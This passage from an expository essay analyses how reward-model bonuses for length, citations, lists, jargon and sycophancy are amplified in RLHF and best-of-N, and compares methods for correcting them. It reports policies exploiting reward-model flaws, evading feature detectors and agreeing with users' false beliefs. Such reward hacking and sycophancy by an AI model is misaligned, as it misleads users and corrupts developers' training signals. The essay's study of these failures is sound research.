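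Suppose the starting policy answers a hard question correctly once in a million attempts, and a correct answer earns 1.0, twice the bonus for sources. Getting it right half the time would add 0.5 to the average score, but the penalty would be about 0.62. The optimal policy therefore gets it right only about 2% of the time. In practice, training may not reach even 2%, because the algorithm can reinforce only what the policy writes, and the policy may never write the correct answer.

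The policy already produces length, polite phrases and lists of references fairly often, and it can easily add them to an answer on almost any subject. Correcting factual errors is harder because it requires different knowledge for each question. A reward model might therefore give a correction twice as much reward as a list of references and still produce a policy that mostly learns to add references.

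The factor p(1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' formula reflects part of this, since it is small when nearly all or nearly none of the starting responses have the feature. They say that a policy confident in its own knowledge is therefore almost immune to the amplification of sycophancy. That holds only if the reward gap is modest relative to β. If citing a source earned a bonus of 0.5 and β were 0.1, a policy that started out citing in just 1% of its answers would end up citing in 60% of them.

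Response length is an early real example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three datasets, and responses grew longer on all of them. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To see what had improved besides length, they grouped responses into bands of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each band. The gain within bands was only 2% of the total gain in score on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions, where responses were already close to the maximum length before training.

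Singhal and colleagues also raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT the average length then reached only 120 tokens, but the score also improved much less. On the other two datasets the length barely changed. A stronger KL penalty restrains every feature at once, so it can't correct the relative weight of length and accuracy if that weight was wrong.

### Choosing the best of several answers

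Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy against it. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this procedure:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the given one. With N = 16, a response at the median has a weight of 0.5^15, about one in 33,000, while one that beats 99% of the others has a weight of 0.86.

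Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, so doubling every score has no effect. The equal-weights argument comes closest to holding here, but best-of-N can still turn a tiny preference into a strong tendency. Suppose we choose the best of 16 answers from a model that includes sources 20% of the time, and the answers would otherwise score the same. Any bonus for sources then makes an answer with sources win whenever at least one of the 16 has them. That happens 97% of the time (1 − 0.8^16), whether the bonus is 0.02 or 0.5.

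The size of the bonus matters when answers differ in other ways, as real answers do, because it determines how large a lead the bonus can overturn. If only one answer in each pair has sources, and the difference between their scores without the bonus is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2.0, a bonus of 0.5 changes the winner in about 10% of pairs, and a bonus of 0.02 in about 0.4%.

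### Tests on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

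They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy became more common where the gap favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with OpenAI's reports of a similar problem in a deployed model.

The split by sign confirms the predicted direction of the change but doesn't test its size, because Shapira and colleagues did not check whether a gap twice as large produced the larger shift that the formula implies. The gaps may also partly reflect style, since the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, and the reward models may have scored agreement higher for its encouraging tone. The main reasons to care about size are the mathematics, which is exact for an ideal optimiser, and the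 growth in response length that Singhal and colleagues saw.

### The smallest correction that holds a behaviour steady

The same formulas tell designers how much to subtract from a reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the one that ordinary training would produce, as measured by KL divergence, among all those no more sycophantic than the starting policy. They proved that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees with the false belief. In terms of the KL coefficient,

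λ = β × ln(w₁ / w₀) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty is the same for every agreeing response to a prompt, so it doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. Among these responses, a good answer keeps its advantage over a bad one.

In the citation example, the formula gives λ = 0.1 × ln(148) ≈ 0.5, which removes the entire bonus. Removing all of it makes sense for agreement with false beliefs, which nobody wants more of, but the designers in this example want more citations, up to a point. If the ceiling is 40% instead of the starting rate of 20%, the same algebra gives a penalty of 0.5 − 0.098 ≈ 0.402 and leaves a bonus of 0.098.

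The right penalty depends on β, the starting policy and the prompt. Calculating one for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which enforces the limit only on average. Both need a reliable way to detect the feature during training, since the policy will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the feature is citations, for example, the policy might mention sources in a form the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, where subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

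### Exaggeration in the reward model itself

A slight preference in the data can become a strong tendency in the policy, even if the reward model learns the preference perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average score between responses with and without a feature equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the response with it. Labellers need to choose the answer with sources only 62% of the time, other things being equal, to produce a bonus of 0.5. With β at 0.1, a policy trained on that bonus cites sources in 97% of its answers.

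Reward learning can also exaggerate a feature's influence. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the preferred response was the longer one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. When reward models trained on these datasets scored sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The percentages and correlations are not directly comparable, because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how much they rise with it. Still, the dataset with the weakest preference for longer responses produced the reward model whose scores followed length most closely.

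To find out why, they tracked the difference between the two scores for each training pair during training. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The pairs with large differences mostly followed the rule that longer is better, including many where the rule was wrong. Length is easier to learn than accuracy, so it accounts for much of the variation in the scores. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often did not always help. In the conversation dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

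Newer reward models have similar problems. Before any reweighting, the model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained in 2026 picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the model was right only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers did not report how strongly their training data favoured such answers, so the results show that the model relies heavily on style more clearly than they show that it exaggerates a preference in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the training data behind widely used reward models. They found that certain features appeared at different rates in chosen and rejected responses, and concluded that standard training magnifies such subtle imbalances.

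The effects of the two stages compound. Suppose the labels justify a bonus of 0.15 for citing sources, but the reward model learns a bonus of 0.30. With β at 0.1 and a starting citation rate of 20%, the policy would cite sources in 83% of its answers, compared with 53% under the justified bonus.

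## The view that a feature is either legitimate or a bias to remove

If a small bonus can grow into a near-certain behaviour, designers may prefer to avoid arguing about small bonuses by sorting features into two groups. They leave the influence of legitimate features, such as accuracy, as the reward model learned it, and remove the influence of everything else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and a few "causal" attributes, such as factuality and relevance. The paper treats length, formatting and similar features as "spurious", so if two answers have the same causal attributes, a difference in length makes neither of them better.

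### Why zero is an attractive target

A target of zero avoids the problem of units, because a bonus of zero stays zero when every score doubles. Zero is also safe at any β because, other things being equal, a feature with no bonus keeps its starting odds however strong the optimisation. With no bonus, the citation rate in the earlier best-of-16 example would have stayed at 20% instead of rising to 97%.

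The rule is also easy to audit, because an auditor only has to score counterfactual pairs and check that the average difference is close to zero. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, but that choice depends more on the precision of the measurement than on how much anyone values the feature. Designers may agree that extra spaces between words should add nothing to the reward even if they would never agree on whether sources should add 0.02 or 0.15.

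Removal also closes an easy route to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better answers. Features that are easy to produce, such as length and stock phrases, no longer raise the score.

### Four ways to remove an influence

ODIN, a 2024 method that later researchers use as a baseline, gives the reward model two output layers instead of one. Training separates the part of the score that follows length from the part that doesn't, and developers discard the length part before training a policy. When Bu and colleagues applied ODIN to a reward model for long-form questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.51 to −0.07.

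Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, left the reward model alone and corrected its scores afterwards. They assumed that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They also assumed that true quality is unrelated to length, so that any trend of scores with length must be bias. They estimated the trend r̂ by fitting a line around each length, giving more weight to responses of similar length, and then subtracted it:

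corrected difference = [r(A) − r(B)] − γ × [r̂(length of A) − r̂(length of B)].

With γ = 1, the correction removes the whole trend. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, it raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by about 2.9 points, or by 3.11 when combined with a fixed penalty per character. Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to choose training examples for two language models. Win rates, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, were about 7 to 10 points higher than with training on the original scores, and the answers were shorter. These results are mainly of historical interest because the reward models date from August 2024 or earlier and most of them favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalise them.

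A third approach works inside the reward model. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for verbosity. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, the correction replaces h with

h − α(p·h)p.

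With α = 1, the correction removes the entire component of h along p. The final score is usually a weighted sum w·h, so the correction subtracts α(p·h)(w·p) from it, an amount that differs between responses.

Fein and colleagues tested this on sets of 64 answers to the same prompt. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on school mathematics problems. When the reward models chose the best of the 64 mathematics answers, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on a broad test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

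Crome, the method Srivastava and colleagues propose, changes the training data. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for a question, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The better version is labeled the winner. To remove spurious influences, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, but they still differ in length and style, so the reward model learns to ignore those differences. Unlike the other three methods, Crome doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features in advance.

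Crome raised the RewardBench score of a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. The improved and worsened answers probably account for part of that gain, but adding ties did better than using those answers alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between rewritten responses. In one version, a language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. That version did best on a test with responses that were reworded or cluttered with irrelevant text, while ties between answers paired with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

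Crome's training formulas illustrate how a yes-or-no rule omits the size of a feature's influence. Let Δ be the winner's lead in score. For a pair with a definite winner, Crome uses the standard loss −log σ(Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows. For a tie, it minimises −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is lowest at Δ = 0. Training therefore pushes a feature's influence either towards zero or upwards with no set stopping point. A target win rate of 53.7% for the answer with sources would put the minimum at Δ = 0.15, the upper limit in the invented example, but Crome labels pairs only as wins or ties.

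### Features that carry some information

Length is the best-studied case of a partly informative feature. Bu and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with two corrected ones on WebGPT, whose questions call for long answers. One was corrected with ODIN and the other by balancing the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. They also tested their own method, which adapts the influence of length to the prompt.

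| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where people chose the longer answer | Accuracy where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and conclude that removal fails on questions where people want a longer answer. However, they sorted the pairs by which answer won, without checking whether the question needed a longer answer. A model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% in that column and 0% in the next, so any successful correction would produce some of the drop from 80.6% to 54.9%. The fall in overall accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9% is better evidence, because it means that length helped to predict what people chose.

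Defenders of removal can answer that predicting people's choices is the wrong test if people choose long answers out of habit. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* argues along these lines. The longer answer won in 58% of its test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would be right 58% of the time. The paper's length correction lowered a Qwen-based reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer answer had won and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter one had. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. A language model trained on preferences labelled by the corrected reward model wrote answers about 30% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

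That is a good reply to anyone who judges a correction by accuracy alone. The policies that Bu and colleagues trained also give it some support. The policy trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons against the one trained with the uncorrected reward model, lost 31% and tied the rest, even though ODIN was clearly less accurate at predicting people's choices. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so the ODIN policy may have been at a disadvantage. But the reply doesn't show that the right influence is zero. *Bias Fitting* itself leaves that open, partly because users sometimes ask for a longer, more detailed answer.

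The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues starts from two output layers, as ODIN does, but keeps both. A third layer reads only the prompt x and produces a multiplier m(x), which gives

score = quality score + m(x) × length score.

The multiplier can be large for a request such as "explain to me like I'm five" and close to zero for a narrow factual question. The method had the best overall accuracy in the table. Its policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy and 206 for ODIN.

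The adaptive method's advantage over doing nothing is less secure than its advantage over removal. When Bu and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on two other datasets and with two other base models, the method beat ODIN in all four tests but beat the uncorrected reward model in only one. Even so, it is no longer a yes-or-no method, because m(x) is a size that the model learns from people's choices and adjusts for each prompt.

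Safety training offers a clearer case of length carrying information. Some harmless questions sound dangerous, and the right response to them is a full answer rather than a short refusal. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweighted training pairs to reduce a reward model's reliance on style. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2% where the full answer was also longer or more heavily formatted. They traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had been preferred to a much shorter refusal. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had reversed the label on 27% of them. Setting their weights back to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the improvement on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer.

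### How a correction overshoots

Overcorrection means reducing a feature's influence so far that the reward loses information about quality. *Patterning in Practice* includes an example in which Wang and colleagues, as a check on their main method, reweighted the training pairs by length alone. The longer the winning response was relative to the losing one, the less weight the pair received, except that pairs with extreme differences kept their normal weight.

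Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on test pairs where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on pairs where the right answer was. The reward model had gone from favoring longer or more heavily formatted answers to disfavoring them. On RewardBench 2, a separate and broader test, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 64.6%. Wang and colleagues did a single run without tuning the strength of the correction, and they say a different strength might have worked better, so the result doesn't rule out a simple correction for length. It does show that an instruction to reduce the influence of length needs to specify by how much.

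Designers who want a smaller bonus for a feature can end up penalizing it, even when their correction reaches its target exactly. In the earlier example, answers with sources contained 0.3 fewer errors and scored 0.8 higher on average, but the sources themselves added only 0.5. A method that assumes sources are unrelated to quality will treat the whole 0.8 as bias and subtract it. Answers with and without sources then have the same average score, as intended, but adding sources to an answer without changing anything else lowers its score by 0.3.

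Huang and colleagues recognise that their assumption can fail, for instance when every prompt asks for brevity, and suggest adjusting γ in such cases. The shorter response is the right one in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, so the best value there was 1.4, which goes beyond full removal and leaves a preference for short answers. On WebGPT, however, Bu and colleagues got better accuracy by leaving length some influence than by removing it completely.

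Fein and colleagues found a similar need for adjustment when they attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers. A good reward model should prefer high confidence for correct answers and low confidence for incorrect ones. They measured this by the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct, then varied how strongly they removed the directions for confidence.

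| Reward model | No removal | Half strength | Full removal | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal was best for the first model. For the two built on Llama, it destroyed much of a useful signal, while half-strength removal preserved or improved that signal. Fein and colleagues expected something like this, since a reward model that isn't strongly biased towards confident statements may use them as real evidence. A designer who classed confidence as a bias and removed it fully would have made two of the three reward models worse.

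### What an automated search counts as a bias

Sorting features into two groups also requires finding them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models for much of the searching. For each of 20 topics, one model looks at sample responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models write counterfactual pairs for each proposal. The search keeps the most promising proposals, asks for variations on them and repeats. At the end, models from three companies write new pairs to check the remaining proposals, and the researchers keep only distinct features that people would find undesirable.

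The researchers ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which was then the top model on RewardBench 2. It produced 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words when users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics. Another candidate was an unsourced quotation from an official about an event that never happened, so the researchers tested invented details more generally. On questions about made-up events, such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version containing them only 16% of the time.

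These are useful discoveries, and a designer would want the influence of most of them at zero. But the definition behind the search leaves out complaints about size. Wang and colleagues measure R, the average change in score when a response gains the feature, and J, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with it. A feature is a bias if

R > 0 and J < 0.5.

Suppose sources add 0.5 to the score (R) and the judge prefers the answer with sources 55% of the time (J). Although R is positive, the search would not report a bias, because J is above 0.5. The result would be the same if sources added 5 points. The search would also miss a feature whose influence has the right sign but is too small.

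This could easily happen with lists and a real reward model. Adding a list changed Skywork's score by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. On requests for how-to guides it added 2.30, which gives an answer a 91% chance of beating an otherwise equal one without a list. If a judge preferred the version with a list 60% of the time, that preference would match the direction of the reward model's effect, and the search would drop lists from its results. The search might well find lists before dropping them, because its intermediate rounds favour candidates with a large R.

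Under this definition, whether a feature counts as a bias also depends on the topic. One confirmed bias was suggesting a mental health professional if the subject was causing distress. The judge rated this as worse when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, but few designers would want to remove the suggestion's influence on reward in every conversation. Wang and colleagues search for biases one topic at a time for this reason, and a list of biases without their topics would not show where each one applies.

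### Splitting a feature in two

Defenders of the yes-or-no view can reply that in all these cases the designers described the feature too coarsely. They would say that length is a mixture of information and padding, so designers should approve the information and remove the padding. Fein and colleagues take roughly this approach. They want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, but they don't aim for scores that are unrelated to length. They build their direction from pairs of correct answers.

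*Patterning in Practice* also reports a gain from finer distinctions. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety questions, accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous stayed at 94.6%, whereas the coarse target had reduced it to 52.2%. However, the improvement on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer shrank from 14.2 to 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

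Splitting a feature this way requires examples in which one part changes and the other stays the same. These are easy to make for padding in mathematics, because a language model can lengthen a solution and a program can check that the result is still correct. They are also feasible for citations, since someone can replace a source that supports a claim with one that doesn't. They are harder to make for essays, because an extra paragraph of explanation may be padding for one reader and essential for another.

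Having such examples isn't always enough. Fein and colleagues tried to separate useful agreement with a user from harmful agreement. Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the user's suggested answer 96% of the time when it was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the model favoured it 24% of the time, even on questions the model could otherwise answer. They could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing the useful kind or causing other damage, apparently because the reward model represents both along much the same direction. A method that isn't limited to single directions might do better.

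Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can also change a spurious one, and vice versa. For example, making an explanation clearer often makes it longer. This is one reason they prefer ties under unrelated questions to ties between rewritten answers. Removing one influence can also lead the policy to optimize a correlated feature instead.

Even when a feature can be split into a part that designers accept and a part they reject, the split solves the problem only if the excess reward comes from the rejected part. Sometimes designers accept the whole feature and object only to how much reward it earns, as when a single courteous sentence earns almost as much as a correct answer.

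Some removal methods could reduce a feature's influence to the right size if developers applied them only partially. If a correction has isolated the bonus of 0.5 for sources, running it at 70% strength would leave 0.15, and running it at 96% would leave 0.02. Developers can't choose between those two settings using a rule that only sorts features into legitimate and spurious.

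## The view that the reward should weigh a feature as people do

The people who compare answers may already have chosen a size for the bonus. Suppose they pick an answer with sources over an otherwise identical answer without them 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that rate into a bonus of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. A reward model that adds 0.5 gives sources too much weight, and one that adds 0.05 gives them too little.

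This standard suits reward models because developers train them to predict people's choices, so favouring a feature more than people do is an error. Designers don't have to agree on a number for the feature's influence, and the right size can vary between prompts if people's choices do.

This view sets a standard only for the score, though, because training can still amplify a bonus in the policy even when the bonus matches people's choices exactly.

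### Five features, judged by people and by reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language research, which call for specific answers.

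GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote the answer twice, following the method of Reber and colleagues, to make a counterfactual pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

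For pair i, let Δᵢ be the score of the answer with more of the feature minus the score of the answer with less. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the answer with more of it, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

skew = average of 1[Δᵢ > 0],

miscalibration = average of | 1[Δᵢ > 0] − hᵢ |,

where 1[Δᵢ > 0] equals 1 when Δᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the majority of people prefer different answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues want miscalibration to be zero and skew to be close to the rate at which people choose the feature.

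| Feature | People preferred the answer with more of it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| List structure | about as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | much less often than the reward models | about 61% |

The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for sycophancy and 12.6% for lists. People also disagreed with one another: where there was a clear majority, between 14% and 28% of individual votes went against it or were ties, depending on the feature.

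The jargon result is worse than it looks in the table. If people and reward models had each picked the jargon-heavy answer at the rates shown, but independently, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed slightly more often, so the reward models were apparently no better than chance at predicting which technical answers people would like.

### Mostly a disagreement about direction

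Reward models tended to score longer answers higher, while people preferred the shorter answer about two thirds of the time. Reward models and people also differed in direction on vagueness. Both favored the answer with less jargon more often than not, but the reward models' tendency to do so was much too weak. People were evenly split on sycophancy. The results therefore don't show simply that reward models give all five features too much weight.

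List structure comes closest to the case where designers accept the direction of a feature's influence but question its size. People and reward models both clearly favoured it, and at about the same rate, so by this measure there was no excess influence to remove.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the preferences on the same pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The difference in sign is more important than the difference in size, but they compare only the sizes when they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The averages also combine features that people like, such as lists, with features that they dislike.

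People's preference for a feature also depends on how researchers measure it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, people chose the answer with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. For lists, the two figures were 65.5% and roughly 90%. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. The counterfactual pairs better measure what designers want to know, but the reward models learned from the ordinary pairs, in which answers with jargon were preferred slightly more often.

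### What counting wins leaves out

Suppose one reward model adds 0.02 to the score of any answer with sources, and another adds 5 points. In both models, the version with sources scores higher in every pair, so skew is 100%. If people choose that version 55% of the time, both models appear to overvalue sources, but the first undervalues them, because a bonus of 0.02 predicts a win rate of only 50.5% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The 89.5% for lists could likewise come from a small bonus or an enormous one. Miscalibration has the same weakness because it also uses only the sign of Δᵢ.

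The problem arises partly because a reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time, while people vary. A majority vote hides some of this variation. If each of three judges independently had a 62% chance of preferring the answer with sources, the majority would prefer it 68% of the time. Researchers could instead average σ(Δᵢ) over the pairs and compare the result with the share of individual votes for the answer with sources. This average would rise with the size of the bonus instead of jumping to 100%.

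### Retraining without a stopping point

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on additional pairs of answers to reduce the models' reliance on these features. For each feature, they found training pairs in which neither answer had it, then had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer and kept the original winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. This is a good result for an intervention that requires fairly few resources.

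But the new pairs contain no information about how often people choose the feature. The altered answer always loses, so training keeps lowering the feature's influence, towards zero and then into a penalty, until developers stop. The final level depends on the number of pairs and the length of training. Skew for jargon fell by 25.8 points, which happened to bring it within a point of people's rate. Skew for length fell by 15.2 points but was still about 11 points too high. Skew for lists had matched people's rate to begin with, but it fell by 10 points, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Miscalibration also rose for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

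Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. That is plausible, but with about 100 pairs per feature, neither increase is distinguishable from chance. The same is true of the 3.4-point improvement for length. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clear.

As with Crome, developers could stop at a target win rate. They could let the altered answer win as often as people choose it, about 90% of the time for lists and 21% for jargon.

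Some rewards already penalise departures from a human level in both directions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) multiplies a quality score by a style factor, which is the average of 12 marks for features of writing style. Each mark depends on

z = |x − h| / s,

where x is the amount of the feature in the text, h is the human value for the same item and s is the standard deviation among human texts. A text gets full marks up to z = 1 and then loses marks steadily until z = 4. This specifies how much of a feature a text should contain, and not how many points the feature is worth, but a text can lose marks for having too little as well as too much.

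### Estimating people's weights from Arena votes

Studies with rewritten pairs are small. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had collected more than five million votes by February 2026, and its operators use them to estimate how much voters care about style. The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which adds style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

P(A's answer wins) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

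Here q_A and q_B are the overall strengths of the two chatbots. Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on one style feature, and its γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, then standardised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520. Including the chatbots' strengths keeps the regression from attributing to length the wins that a long-winded chatbot earned by being better overall.

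In 2025 the operators, by then called LMArena, added tone and emojis in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. The length coefficient of 0.238 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one has a 56% chance of beating it. The same lead in lists gives a 50.5% chance.

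That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 90% in the counterfactual pairs because the two measure different things. The first refers to a standard deviation in the relative number of list elements, and the second to restructuring a whole answer. The estimate also depends on the controls. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. A designer who wants to match people's weight for lists has to choose among these estimates, which imply very different bonuses.

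Researchers can apply the standard by fitting the same regression to a reward model's choices on the same pairs. Hou and colleagues did this for citations, and one of the effects they found was clearly in the same direction as for people but too large. A lead of one standard deviation in total citations made people 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. It made Skywork-Critic, the judge trained as a reward model, 12.8 points less likely to do so, which is almost four times the effect.

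LMSYS warns that its estimates are observational, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for quality. It planned randomised trials to separate the two.

### Calibrating a reward model to Arena scores

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Arena results to correct reward models directly. They noticed that reward models gave some chatbots much higher scores than their Arena rankings justified. The overvalued chatbots had all been trained with preference optimisation, so they may have learned the patterns that reward models score highly.

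Their method takes an overvalued chatbot O and a reference chatbot R. Arena summarises each chatbot's record as an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess, which implies that O should beat R with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

Both chatbots answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Zhu and colleagues then find the offset d that makes the average of σ(r_O + d − r_R) equal P. They add d to all of O's scores, use the adjusted scores to decide which answer wins each pair, and retrain the reward model on those pairs.

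Suppose O is 100 Elo points below R, so people should prefer O to R 36% of the time, but the reward model's scores imply 70%. If the difference in scores were the same for every prompt, d would be about −1.4. Unlike skew, this calculation uses the margins between scores, and people's votes determine how large the correction is.

The improvements were largest for the reward models that were furthest from Arena's results. A Skywork reward model's accuracy on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a test in which wrong answers often have an attractive style, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Its average over all subjects rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. The reward model that was closest to Arena's results before calibration became slightly worse on average. Calibrating with a separate offset for each type of prompt worked better than using one offset for all prompts, partly because the mismatch was much larger for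 factual questions than for mathematics.

However, an offset for a whole chatbot changes the reward for all of that chatbot's habits. Before calibration, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the winning answers as in the losing ones. Afterwards the ratio was about 0.6, so the labels now disfavoured emojis. The ratio for bold text fell from about 1.25 to 0.87, while the ratio for length hardly changed. In Arena's own regression, voters are almost indifferent to emojis and slightly favour bold text. These ratios don't hold other features constant, so they can't establish that CHARM overshot, but they do show that a reward model can match people's overall verdict on a chatbot without matching the weight people give each feature.

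### When people's own weighting is the problem

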